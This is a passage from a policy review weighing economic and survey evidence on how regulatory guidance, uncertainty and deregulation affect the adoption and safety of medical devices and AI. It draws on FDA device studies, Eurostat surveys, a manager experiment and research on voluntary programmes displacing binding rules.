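In the waiting model, an agency can cause delays by promising an answer and not giving one. FDA came close to doing this with nanomedicine, the use of tiny engineered particles in treatment. In July 2007, an FDA task force reported that the agency's existing powers were adequate for such products and that the particles might change a product's regulatory route. FDA said that guidance would follow, and it published the first draft in June 2011.

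Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, looked for the effect in patent citations. When a patent cites a research paper, the inventor has probably used the science in it. The researchers compared 41,321 papers on nanoscale drug delivery with 2,705 on synthetic biology, another new field, for which no US agency had made a similar announcement. After the FDA report, patent citations to new drug delivery papers fell substantially relative to citations to new synthetic biology papers. The drop was largest for papers on emerging topics. Kwon and colleagues also examined how often firms applied to FDA in the year before and the year after the draft guidance, and concluded that the uncertainty had probably held back business activity.

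This fits the waiting model, but an expectation of tougher rules would explain it almost as well. FDA had told firms that the rules for their products might change, and a firm that expected tougher rules would have held back even if it had been certain what they would be. The comparison with synthetic biology also assumes that the two fields would otherwise have followed the same trend. If synthetic biology became more useful to inventors after 2007 for scientific reasons, nanomedicine would look worse by comparison even if it had not declined.

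Funding is another early sign of confidence in a technology, though it does not establish adoption. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied the UK's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which selected financial firms try new products on real customers under the regulator's supervision. Firms that entered later raised more capital than comparable firms outside. The researchers attributed this partly to less uncertainty about regulation and partly to investors learning more about the firms. Since the regulator chooses which firms enter, investors may well have treated admission as a mark of quality. A published guidance document cannot give any particular firm that mark.

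### When FDA really does relax the rules

The best economic evidence on removing reviews comes from binding decisions, not from exemption guidance. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied established types of device that FDA moved to a lower risk class. Moving a device from Class III to Class II, as FDA did with soft contact lenses in 1994, replaces the full approval process with a lighter one, in which the maker usually has to show that its device is similar enough to one already on sale. Moving a device from Class II to Class I, as with ventilator tubing, generally leaves the maker with little to do beyond registering. In a survey, manufacturers reported an average cost of $75 million for the Class III process and $24 million for the Class II process.

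Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in their class, with others that treat the same kind of ailment, and with devices that FDA moved only years later. Makers found the timing of moves hard to predict. The move took about ten years for contact lenses, and many moves to Class I followed an act of Congress and depended on a cut-off in injury reports that FDA had not disclosed. The devices that moved showed no unusual trend beforehand. Rogers therefore has a stronger basis for causal claims than Stern, who had only four guidance documents to study.

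The move from Class III to Class II increased patents and new device submissions by 140% to 315%, depending on the comparison. The number of entirely new firms rose by 600%, from a base of about one firm per device type per decade to roughly seven. Firms with the least experience with the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Prices of the medical procedures that used the devices did not measurably change.

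After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Total patenting rose by 62%, though this increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Rogers estimated that procedure prices fell by 32% when using a language model to match procedures to the devices they depended on, but by only about 13% when using matches made by human coders.

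The safety results also differ between the two kinds of move. After moves to Class I, reported hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%, and deaths probably fell too. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, Class II clearance gave many makers substantial protection against lawsuits, which they lost when FDA stopped reviewing their products. Two results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which can't escape a big damages award through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. Safety also did not improve when FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such protection to lose.

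For moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious harm, but the preferred comparison suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. Only 12 device types made this move on FDA's own initiative, so the lack of a statistically significant result is weak evidence that harm did not increase. The figures also count reported harm, which may have risen because patients used the devices more. Rogers could check for this using records of use for 15 of the device types that moved to Class I, where the improvement held up, but had such records for only three of the 12 that moved to Class II.

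The age of the technology also seems to matter. Rogers fitted a line relating each device type's age to the later change in the share of injury reports that were serious. For moves from Class III to Class II, the line predicted a rise in that share for device types younger than about 30 years and a fall for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing age was about 63 years. These figures are rough, but the pattern is plausible because engineers can prevent a failure more easily once they have seen it happen. The hospital's triage tool is decades short of either age. If its vendor is a start-up with few assets, the threat of a lawsuit would also give it less reason to be careful. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would monitor safety.

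The estimated sizes of these effects have changed considerably between drafts. In the November 2023 version, Rogers (2023) reported that moves to Class I increased the number of new firms by 200% and reduced procedure prices by 25%, and estimated that deregulating every Class II device could yield gains of up to $132 billion a year. The 2025 version limits its case to devices old enough that their risks are well known. The direction of the main effects has stayed the same, so it deserves more trust than any single percentage.

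Binding deregulation offers only indirect evidence about guidance. Firms might respond less to an enforcement policy that FDA can easily withdraw. The liability effect could carry over, since a manufacturer that sells without review presumably has no clearance to cite in court. But the devices Rogers studied had long records of use before FDA deregulated them, and an agency can exempt a class of software that has almost no such record.

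### Earlier stents and larger trials

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to measure what patients gain from the testing that a review demands, which neither Stern nor Rogers measured directly. They studied coronary stents, using the difference between US and European rules. The FDA required a large randomised trial. Until the EU tightened its rules, European approval often required only laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group.

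In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town report that European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe almost a year earlier. European doctors also knew less about the stents they were implanting. Makers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved but for only 20% of those sold only in Europe. Among stents with a published trial, the FDA-approved ones had an average of 1,313 trial patients and the European ones had 280.

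That difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose every patient in a trial received the new stent and none had a particular complication. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a trial of 280 patients could rule out a complication rate above about 1 in 93, and a trial of 1,313 could rule out a rate above about 1 in 440. A fault that harms one patient in 200 could easily go undetected in the smaller trial. According to Grennan and Town, recruiting the extra patients took about nine months.

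Grennan and Town had data on which stents hospitals used, so theirs is one of the few studies here that observes adoption. The stents that never reached the US made up 81% of the products on sale in Europe but only 23% of the stents implanted there. Europe's wider choice was therefore worth less than the count of products suggests. Makers may have taken only their best stents to the US, so the figures don't prove that doctors were following the evidence from trials. In the study's economic model, though, the European market would shrink considerably if nobody tested stents at all, because doctors would not trust them enough to use them.

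The model also estimates that total benefit was highest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required, and that more testing would have raised the benefit to Europe by 3% to 7%. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* reports that US policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. European doctors also learned from American trials, so the benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4% if the US had reduced its testing to the European level. An agency that waives its own tests may therefore appear to have better judgment than it does while a stricter agency elsewhere keeps producing the evidence.

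Grennan and Town warn against applying these numbers to other products. Stents vary a lot in quality and a bad one is hard to remove, so testing is worth more for them than for a tool that a hospital can switch off. Still, the study weakens the assumption that earlier permission means earlier use, because people who don't know whether a product works may wait for the evidence that a lighter rule no longer requires.

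### Is uncertainty worse than regulation?

In their April 2026 review, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen called regulatory uncertainty "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". They draw on the findings about medical devices and nanomedicine, which both suggest that unclear requirements cause delay. But neither Stern nor Kwon and colleagues compared the harm from uncertainty with the harm from regulation. Stern compared clearer and less clear versions of the same strict review. To support the claim, a study would have to vary strictness and clarity separately and measure how each affects the same outcome.

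Rogers's results make the ranking harder to accept. Relaxing a known and stable requirement more than doubled new device submissions, which suggests that regulation itself is a substantial burden. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen judged regulation mainly from studies of the EU's data-protection law and broad comparisons between Europe and the US, and they had good reason to call that evidence mixed. The device studies also suggest that strictness and uncertainty are partly the same burden. Firms with the least experience of FDA responded most to lighter rules, and guidance, like experience, teaches firms how to satisfy FDA.

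Uncertainty does not discourage every firm. Keum (2020), in *Policy Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism*, found that when US economic policy was uncertain, firms that were behind in their industries innovated more relative to the leaders, though this could mean that all firms innovated less and the leaders cut back most. Kwon and colleagues also cite research on German power companies, which did not necessarily postpone investment while the rules of Europe's carbon market were unsettled. The safer conclusion is that uncertainty often delays expensive commitments, but nobody has shown it to be worse than regulation in general.

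Some of the evidence against strict rules is weak too. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU's newer device rules reduce innovation was, until recently, based largely on firms' own accounts. Firms' reports of legal uncertainty about AI have the same weakness, since a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to complain about unclear ones.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used market data to estimate the effect of AI guidance on adoption or on the safety records of AI medical devices. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen apply the older findings to AI by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for an AI product that FDA still has to approve, because guidance can shorten that review, as it may have done for stents. It is much weaker for a hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters, because there is no review to shorten.

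## Surveys and a randomised experiment on firms' decisions to adopt AI

Stern's records show how long the FDA took to review heart devices, but not how many hospitals used them. Researchers can study the decision to adopt more directly by asking the managers who make it. Statistics offices ask firms that don't use AI why they don't. One research team randomly assigned managers to receive different legal news, then recorded their plans for AI.

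### Reasons firms give for not using AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes survey results for firms with at least ten staff, outside farming, mining and finance. Firms that have considered AI but don't use it can choose several reasons from a list, including "lack of clarity on the legal consequences", as INE, Spain's statistics office, words it. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 53.6% of these firms chose legal uncertainty in 2025, making it the second most common reason after a lack of expertise (70.3%). Of the same firms, 52.7% chose worries about data protection, and only 17.8% said AI was not useful to them.

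*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, points out that only 11.1% of Europe's firms had considered AI without using it. About half of those firms named legal uncertainty as a reason, which is about 6% of all firms. Another 20% already used AI, and roughly 69% had never considered it, so they were not asked for a reason.

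Taken at face value, these answers imply that guidance alone could raise adoption from 20% to at most about 23%. Suppose guidance removed every legal doubt, and every firm that had named legal doubt but not a lack of expertise then adopted AI. Because 70.3% of the firms that had considered AI named a lack of expertise, at most the other 29.7% could adopt, which is 3.3% of all firms. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some of those firms also had other reasons for not adopting. But this calculation leaves out firms that never considered AI because they assumed it was legally risky, and firms that already use AI but would use it more if the law were clearer.

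*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) breaks down the 2025 answers for larger firms. Its percentages are much lower, apparently because they are shares of all firms in each size class.

| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 staff | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
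| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Markeviciute takes the last row as a sign that most businesses understand AI might be useful to them. The figures can't support that, because most firms that saw no use for AI would not have considered it, and so would not have reached the question. By contrast, in a German survey, almost 90% of workplaces without AI saw no possible application for it, according to IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), a release from Germany's employment research institute. Guidance about the law has little to offer firms that don't want AI.

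The differences between size classes do hint that legal uncertainty matters to firms that come close to adopting AI. In 2025, 55% of the largest firms and 30% of the medium-sized ones used AI. If the table's percentages are shares of all firms, about 18% of large non-users named legal uncertainty, compared with 11% of medium-sized non-users. Perhaps firms discover legal problems only once they have a particular project for their lawyers to review.

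### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A firm that has never tried to adopt AI hasn't found out what would stop it. The hospital from the earlier examples might tick "legal consequences" after a ten-minute discussion, then get full legal clarity and discover that it can't connect the triage tool to its patient records. Since firms may tick several boxes, the answers also don't show which reason was decisive. The percentages for legal uncertainty and missing expertise add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the firms that had considered AI must have named both, and removing only one of these obstacles might not change their decision.

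Firms may also blame the law in the hope of lighter rules, yet they still rank a lack of expertise first, which makes that ranking more credible.

Firms that sincerely cite "legal consequences" could mean copyright, employment law, a customer's lawsuit or the AI Act, and one agency's guidance would deal with only some of these. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, but the share of firms naming legal uncertainty barely changed, from 52.5% in the 2024 survey to 53.6% in the 2025 survey. Firms showed no quick gain in confidence, though most of the Act's duties had yet to apply, so this is a poor test of whether binding law settles their doubts.

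National figures are even more erratic. In Bulgaria, the share naming a lack of expertise rose by 11 percentage points in a year, while the share naming legal uncertainty fell by three. Only about one in twenty Bulgarian firms had considered AI without using it, so a change in which firms are in that group could shift the percentages considerably.

### AI use while legal questions stayed open

AI use grew fast while the law remained unsettled, which suggests that legal doubt was not a general barrier. Eurostat's figure for the EU rose from 8.1% of firms in 2023 to 20% in 2025, though part of the increase in the last year came from adding an eighth technology to the definition. Destatis's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share of German firms with at least ten staff that use AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. For much of that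 time, firms did not know when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would start. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU's governments adopted the regulation postponing the high-risk duties only on 29 June.

Other German surveys give higher figures. The industry association Bitkom found in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) that 57% of firms used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier. In *KI in Unternehmen*, Engels and Scheufen (2026) put the share at six in ten for industry and related services. These surveys cover different groups of firms, so the official figure is best for tracking change, but all of them show rapid growth.

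Use might have grown even faster with clear law, so this growth doesn't prove that legal doubt is harmless. The growth also consists largely of uses that firms can easily abandon. Engels and Scheufen note in their subtitle that many firms use only free tools. In a European Central Bank survey of euro area firms, 70% used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026). Firms lose little if they have to give up free tools, as with rented software, so legal doubt should hardly delay their use.

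The German figures by type of technology fit this pattern. In Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), 59% of the firms that use AI create images, video or audio with it, 27% use it to automate workflows or help with decisions, and 5% use it to move machines autonomously. A triage tool built into a hospital's emergency department is more like the rarer uses. Counting every AI user equally would hide a delay in the purchases where legal doubt should matter most.

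### What managers read in the experiment

An experiment can show whether legal information changes managers' plans without asking them to identify their motives. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) ran one online in August 2019 with US managers in healthcare, retail and transport, recruited through a commercial survey panel, and reported it in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*. They kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses after excluding non-managers, people at firms with fewer than 50 employees and inattentive respondents. The same team published a journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022).

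Every manager read a paragraph about the benefits that early adopters of AI had gained. The control group then read that businesses would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. Each of the others read one of four texts about the law.

- The general text described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress. Firms would have to disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, accuracy and fairness to a government agency.
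- The agency text depended on the manager's industry. Healthcare managers read that FDA planned to approve AI products before sale and to approve later changes to them. Transport managers read that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was removing barriers and issuing voluntary guidance. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require firms to assess and disclose their systems' effects, and that new guidelines would come in 2020.
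- The existing-law text was a reminder that firms using AI were already open to claims over negligence and discrimination.
- The privacy text described a California law on personal data that was about to take effect.

All the managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to "ten or more". The average was 3.4. They also divided an imaginary AI budget among six purposes and rated the importance of several ethical issues.

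| Text | Change in number of processes | Statistically significant at the 5% level? | Change in share of budget for AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bill | −0.55 | Yes | +3.0 points |
| Industry's own agency | −0.39 | No | +2.2 points |
| Existing law | −0.62 | Yes | +2.7 points |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | Yes | +0.4 points |

The general bill reduced planned adoption by about 16% of the average. All four texts also increased the importance that managers gave to safety and accidents. Some raised concern about privacy or transparency too, but none measurably changed concern about layoffs. Managers planned to devote a larger share of spending to AI strategy, mainly by reducing the shares for training staff and buying AI packages. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the team's summary, describes the results as a trade-off between ethical awareness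 and adoption.

Small firms accounted for most of the fall in planned adoption. Each text reduced planned adoption by roughly a fifth at firms with revenue below $10 million, but none had a statistically significant effect at larger firms.

### Agency rules and general rules

The evidence is thin for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agency-specific regulation deters adoption less than general regulation. Its estimated deterrent effect is smaller by only 0.17 processes, which is less than the standard error of either estimate, and the paper reports no test of whether the difference could be chance. The true effect of the agency-specific text could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.87 processes to a rise of 0.10, a range that includes the estimated effect of the general bill.

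The average for the agency text combines three different messages. Healthcare managers who read the agency text learned about the most demanding regime, FDA approval before sale, but planned only about 3% fewer processes than the control group. Those who read about the general bill planned about 16% fewer. The waiting model would predict this difference if managers saw the FDA's process as strict but familiar. However, each group had so few healthcare managers that the FDA text might really have reduced adoption by 20% or increased it by 16%.

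Retail managers who read that guidelines were coming cut their AI adoption plans by more than a fifth. This fits the prediction that firms buy less before promised guidance arrives. But retail managers reacted about as strongly to the other three texts, which didn't promise guidelines, so the promise itself may have had no effect.

The NHTSA text is the closest the experiment came to testing nonbinding guidance. Transport managers who read it planned to use AI in about 5% more processes than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated safety as more important. Voluntary guidance might therefore lead managers to give safety more weight without discouraging them from using AI. However, each group contained only about 46 transport managers, and the text also mentioned existing safety standards and unmanned vehicles on city streets. None of the four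 texts reduced planned adoption in transport, so the lack of a reduction with the NHTSA text can't be attributed to the guidance being voluntary.

The text about existing law had the largest estimated negative effect on adoption, although it announced no new duty. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that legal information speeds adoption. Lee and colleagues attribute it to managers' uncertainty about how existing laws apply to AI, but fear of lawsuits would explain it equally well. Guidance that accurately listed every law a hospital could break might lead the hospital to buy fewer AI tools.

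### Limits of the experiment

Managers stated their intentions in a survey that took about seven minutes, and they did not have to commit to their plans or justify them to colleagues. Someone who has just read about regulators may give the cautious answer that seems appropriate, then behave as before. The Brookings summary acknowledges that the findings concern intent, not behaviour.

The respondents may not have had the same idea of AI as the researchers. According to the paper's summary statistics, 77% worked at firms that already used machine learning, while the introduction they had all read put the share of companies with any AI in their business processes at 47%. Comparisons between the groups are still fair because the managers were assigned at random, but the managers may not be typical, and "3.4 processes" may have meant very different things to different people.

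The survey defined spending on AI strategy as developing an AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy, so an increase in it is not an increase in safety spending. A manager could spend more on it by hiring consultants to find new markets, for example. None of the six budget items covered testing, so the experiment cannot show whether firms would have checked their systems more carefully.

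The texts also varied in several ways at once. The FDA text differed from the general bill in the agency it named, the industry it covered and the strictness of its demands. To isolate the effect of clarity, the experiment would have needed to give managers vague and precise versions of the same requirement. Most of the texts described possible or actual binding duties, and none described a regulator waiving a review. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about exemption guidance.

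The experiment also predates generative AI as an everyday office tool. Managers in 2019 were answering questions about machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Adopting AI then usually meant a project with specialists and a budget, whereas an employee can now start using it in an afternoon. Legal news might affect that employee's choice less, or managers might not know about the choice at all. The size of the 2019 effects is therefore weak evidence about firms today.

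### The missing experiment

An experiment on guidance itself would compare four situations: no guidance and no promise of any, evidence guidance, exemption guidance, and a binding rule. The evidence guidance would have to recommend the same trial that the binding rule requires. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether firms were responding to the document's legal force or its content.

Random assignment is difficult because guidance is public. A regulator cannot keep half the country's hospitals from reading it, and lying to them about the law would be unacceptable. The regulator could instead randomise by type of product. For example, an agency planning to deal with 80 types of low-risk software could randomly choose which treatment each type gets first. Only types that the agency would be content to exempt anyway should be eligible for random exemption. After two or three years, the agency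 could give every type the treatment it thought best. The experiment would mainly test the waiting model's prediction that guidance brings adoption forward.

Such a study would need to be large. Suppose 20% of hospitals adopt a tool within a year without guidance and 30% do so with it. If researchers could assign hospitals individually, they would need about 290 in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 in each group. Assigning product types would give less precise results, because hospitals tend to make similar decisions about the same type of product. With 20 types in each group, the study could detect only a big effect.

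A cheaper study could start after an agency has published guidance. The agency would send a plain summary to a random half of hospitals, so that some knew more about the law than others. The same law would apply to every hospital, so it would not need to be assigned at random. Half of the summaries could state that the agency had not tested any product, to separate the effect of legal clarity from that of mistaken trust. The study would understate the effect of guidance if the other hospitals heard about it anyway, and it could not compare guidance with a binding rule.

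Either study should record when each hospital first used the tool in routine patient care, and follow the hospitals for several years to see whether those without guidance catch up. It should also record how much money and staff time vendors and hospitals put into testing the tool before routine use, and whether that testing amounted to safety assurance.

The two outcomes are much more informative together. If evidence guidance speeds adoption as much as exemption guidance does, the agency gains no speed by giving up its review. If exemption guidance brings tools into use a year sooner, the effect on patients depends on how hospitals respond. Patients may be no worse off if hospitals run more trials of their own, but if hospitals run fewer, more patients will encounter tools nobody has checked.

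## Does guidance displace binding safety rules? Experiments and agency records

Even if guidance doesn't change any hospital's buying plans, it could make patients less safe by leading officials or the public to give up on a binding rule. In the pre-emption model, firms bring this about by improving just enough that campaigning for the rule is no longer worthwhile. Some researchers have looked for displacement by asking people how voluntary measures change their support for a rule, and others have searched agency documents for signs that officials use guidance to avoid writing rules.

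### Voluntary programmes and support for a ban

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, three Stanford researchers asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about their support for strict environmental rules, such as a ban on neonics, insecticides that may harm bees. Participants then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step and answered again. The researchers varied how much the companies did and whether all or only half of them took part. In the modest version for neonics, the makers offered farmers free training in safe use. In the more demanding version, they also stopped selling to farmers whose crops attract bees.

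The table gives the change in support, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three of the samples in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The ranges cover the first, second and third issues that each person considered.

| Group | People | All firms, demanding step | All firms, modest step | Half of firms, either step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
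| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials (2015) | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Voluntary programmes also reduced ordinary citizens' support for bans on neonicotinoid pesticides and on selling bluefin tuna in two online experiments from 2018, each with about 2,000 adults. The effect was larger when every company joined. Participants did not distinguish between modest and demanding programmes, so firms that wanted to avoid a ban would have had little reason to choose a demanding one if they considered only public opinion.

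The effect was largest when every firm took part. In 2016 the researchers surveyed another 608 officials and varied the share of firms taking part. In the officials' first answers, support for the rule fell by 3 to 5 points when three quarters of firms or fewer joined, by 8 points when 95% joined, and by 15 points when all of them did. A few firms that refuse to join can apparently keep a rule on the agenda.

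Most people in the main experiments saw both versions, and a programme that covers half an industry looks unimpressive next to one that covers all of it. But in first answers, given before people could compare the two, programmes that covered half the industry still reduced support by 3 to 8 points.

The experiments are also limited in what they can show about binding rules in general, because the question let people support or oppose a strict measure, usually a ban, but not choose a milder one. Someone who stops supporting a ban on neonics after hearing about the training may still want a law that makes the training compulsory. For the triage tool, the relevant choice is between recommending a test and requiring it, and hardly anyone proposes to outlaw such tools.

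Most of the officials were also not regulators. Only 9% of those invited in 2015 completed the survey. About three quarters of the respondents worked in local government, many as council members, commissioners or mayors, and roughly 100 were federal. The survey results are better evidence about local politicians than about the staff who would draft a rule for medical software.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

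Later work found much less displacement among the general public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using material published by real companies. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for rules on neonicotinoid pesticides by about 3 points out of 100.

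Kim and colleagues think two opposing reactions nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart were more likely to believe that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support.

The Walmart test concerned one company, so it did not meet the condition of nearly complete participation. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the earlier experiment's industry-wide version. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information. This conflicts with the 2018 results on the same insecticides. Voluntary programmes seem to reduce public support for a ban sometimes, but not reliably or by much. The evidence for activists and officials is stronger, though Kim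 and colleagues did not retest either group.

If firms reduce support for a rule by exaggerating what they have done, critics might restore that support by exposing them. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this with 2,112 Swiss voters. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to reduce emissions. Others read the same text followed by an article accusing the firms of greenwashing (making a business look greener than it is). A comparison group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

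Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered belief in the effectiveness of the firms' efforts by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but it hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. Support for strict legislation did not measurably change. Support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the firms' side, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance.

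The firms' own text had barely lowered average support for regulation, so the accusation had little lost support to restore. But people on the left and those who cared most about the environment did become less supportive after reading about the firms' efforts, and the accusation brought their support back to about the comparison group's level. Among people on the right, the accusation tended to raise support above that level. Kolcava concludes that shifts in public opinion are unlikely to discipline firms and that organised campaigns and petitions remain important.

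### From company programmes to agency guidance

None of these experiments tested guidance from a regulator. Participants learned that companies had acted, whereas guidance usually describes only what an agency would like companies to do. If every maker of triage software adopted an agency's recommended tests, this would resemble an industry-wide programme. If only a few did, the experiments suggest that most supporters of a rule would still support it, provided they knew how few companies had adopted the tests.

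Readers can discount a company's pledge because the company has an obvious interest. Guidance comes from the agency that would write the rule, so people may assume that the agency is already dealing with the problem. Guidance could also have the opposite effect, since an agency that publishes recommended tests has shown that they are feasible, which makes a requirement easier to defend. The experiments with Walmart and tuna fishing don't show which effect would be stronger.

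Exemption guidance differs even more from what the researchers tested, because the firms promise nothing and the agency can waive a review without changing anyone's opinion.

The best recent survey of what people want from AI rules also does not settle whether guidance displaces binding safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, put governments or technology firms in charge, and set national or international rules.

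Participants chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. Their preference for government over firms was only about a quarter as large. People in Brazil slightly preferred firms, people in India and South Africa had no clear preference between the two, and neither did participants overall when the proposals concerned AI in the workplace. In China, the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant.

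These figures describe what people prefer. The experiment did not test whether a voluntary measure changes those preferences, and it did not compare binding with nonbinding rules. "Government" in these proposals means that a public authority is in charge, which could describe either a regulation or a guidance document. People who care a lot about safety and less about who provides it might accept a convincing voluntary scheme or reject it as too weak. To find out, Lundgren and Tallberg would have had to show some participants a real guidance document first, then compare their support for a binding test with that of the other participants.

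### Do agencies use guidance to avoid writing rules?

Guidance could also displace rules inside an agency, even if public opinion doesn't change. Writing a regulation takes years and invites lawsuits, and an agency can avoid most of that by issuing guidance. Legal scholars had long suspected that agencies were turning to guidance for this reason, according to the law site Jotwell's review of Raso's work.

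Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, carried out the first large-scale test of whether agencies choose guidance to escape the rulemaking procedure, using data from a 2007 order in which President George W. Bush subjected guidance to standard review. No record states that motive directly, so Raso looked for indirect evidence. An agency head who wants to avoid scrutiny gains most from guidance when Congress or the president disagrees with the policy, when a court challenge is likely, or when time in office is short. Raso checked whether agencies' use of guidance varied with these pressures, whether they issued important guidance on a large scale compared with rules, and whether they used it for ideological policies.

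The answer to each question was no. Raso concluded that agencies do not often use guidance to avoid making significant rules, and that anyone who wants to restrict guidance should first produce evidence of abuse.

That is the best evidence against widespread displacement in US agencies, though it is indirect and covers the years before 2010. It also describes what agencies do frequently, and an agency could behave well in hundreds of routine documents and still use one to postpone an important safety rule. Officials who sincerely think guidance is enough for now displace a rule just as effectively as those who want to avoid a hearing.

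Haim's newer study, *How Binding Is Administrative Guidance?*, seems at first to contradict Raso's conclusion. Haim used software to search nearly 70,000 documents, issued by three federal agencies between 1970 and 2022, for the expressions that courts treat as signs of a binding or nonbinding text. Guidance became more common and more assertive over the decades, until its language was nearly as binding as that of regulations. The documents that judges struck down as too binding did not differ substantially in wording from those they upheld, so wording did not explain the courts' decisions.

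Haim infers that guidance has become a main instrument of policy. Raso's result is compatible with this, because agencies could rely heavily on guidance without choosing it to avoid scrutiny. But assertive wording is weak evidence that guidance replaced rules, since a document full of commands may only repeat a regulation. If an agency did replace a planned rule with equally strict guidance, the public may not have lost much protection, depending on whether firms follow the guidance.

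### Why firms follow guidance

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on Parrillo's interviews with 135 officials, company lawyers, executives and campaigners in eight areas of regulation. He asked each to suggest others who knew the subject. This method is good for learning how guidance works in practice, but it cannot measure how often firms follow guidance.

The pressure to follow guidance comes mostly from the law behind it, and is strong where a firm needs the agency's approval before it can act. In 2006 FDA issued a regulation on the prescribing information required in drug applications, then quickly published about twenty guidance documents. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer, told Parrillo that everybody knew they would have to follow these documents, because no company wants to argue with the agency that decides on its drug. Firms that deal with one regulator for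 years also want to stay on good terms with it, and many employ compliance staff who argue for following its advice. Even a firm that expects to win an enforcement case may follow guidance to avoid the cost of fighting one.

The pressure is weak where these conditions are missing. Parrillo's examples include workplace safety outside large firms and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work.

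How well guidance substitutes for a rule can therefore depend on whether the agency still reviews the product. If FDA recommends a trial for AI devices that it still reviews, makers will probably run the trial. If it stops reviewing triage tools and recommends the same trial, a vendor that skips the trial risks little from the agency, though it may still worry about lawsuits or demanding customers. Displacement would do the most damage where an agency relies on advice instead of review.

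### Guidance that loosens a rule

Firms have the motive and the lawyers to complain about guidance they find too strict, but when guidance relaxes a requirement, the people who lose protection are often patients, workers or consumers who have never heard of it.

FDA had announced levels of contaminants in food below which it would not take action. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a US appeals court struck down the announcement because FDA had in effect bound itself to those levels without inviting public comment. Parrillo found that agencies have often responded to decisions like this by stating more firmly that their guidance is not binding, rather than by writing rules in which the public has a say.

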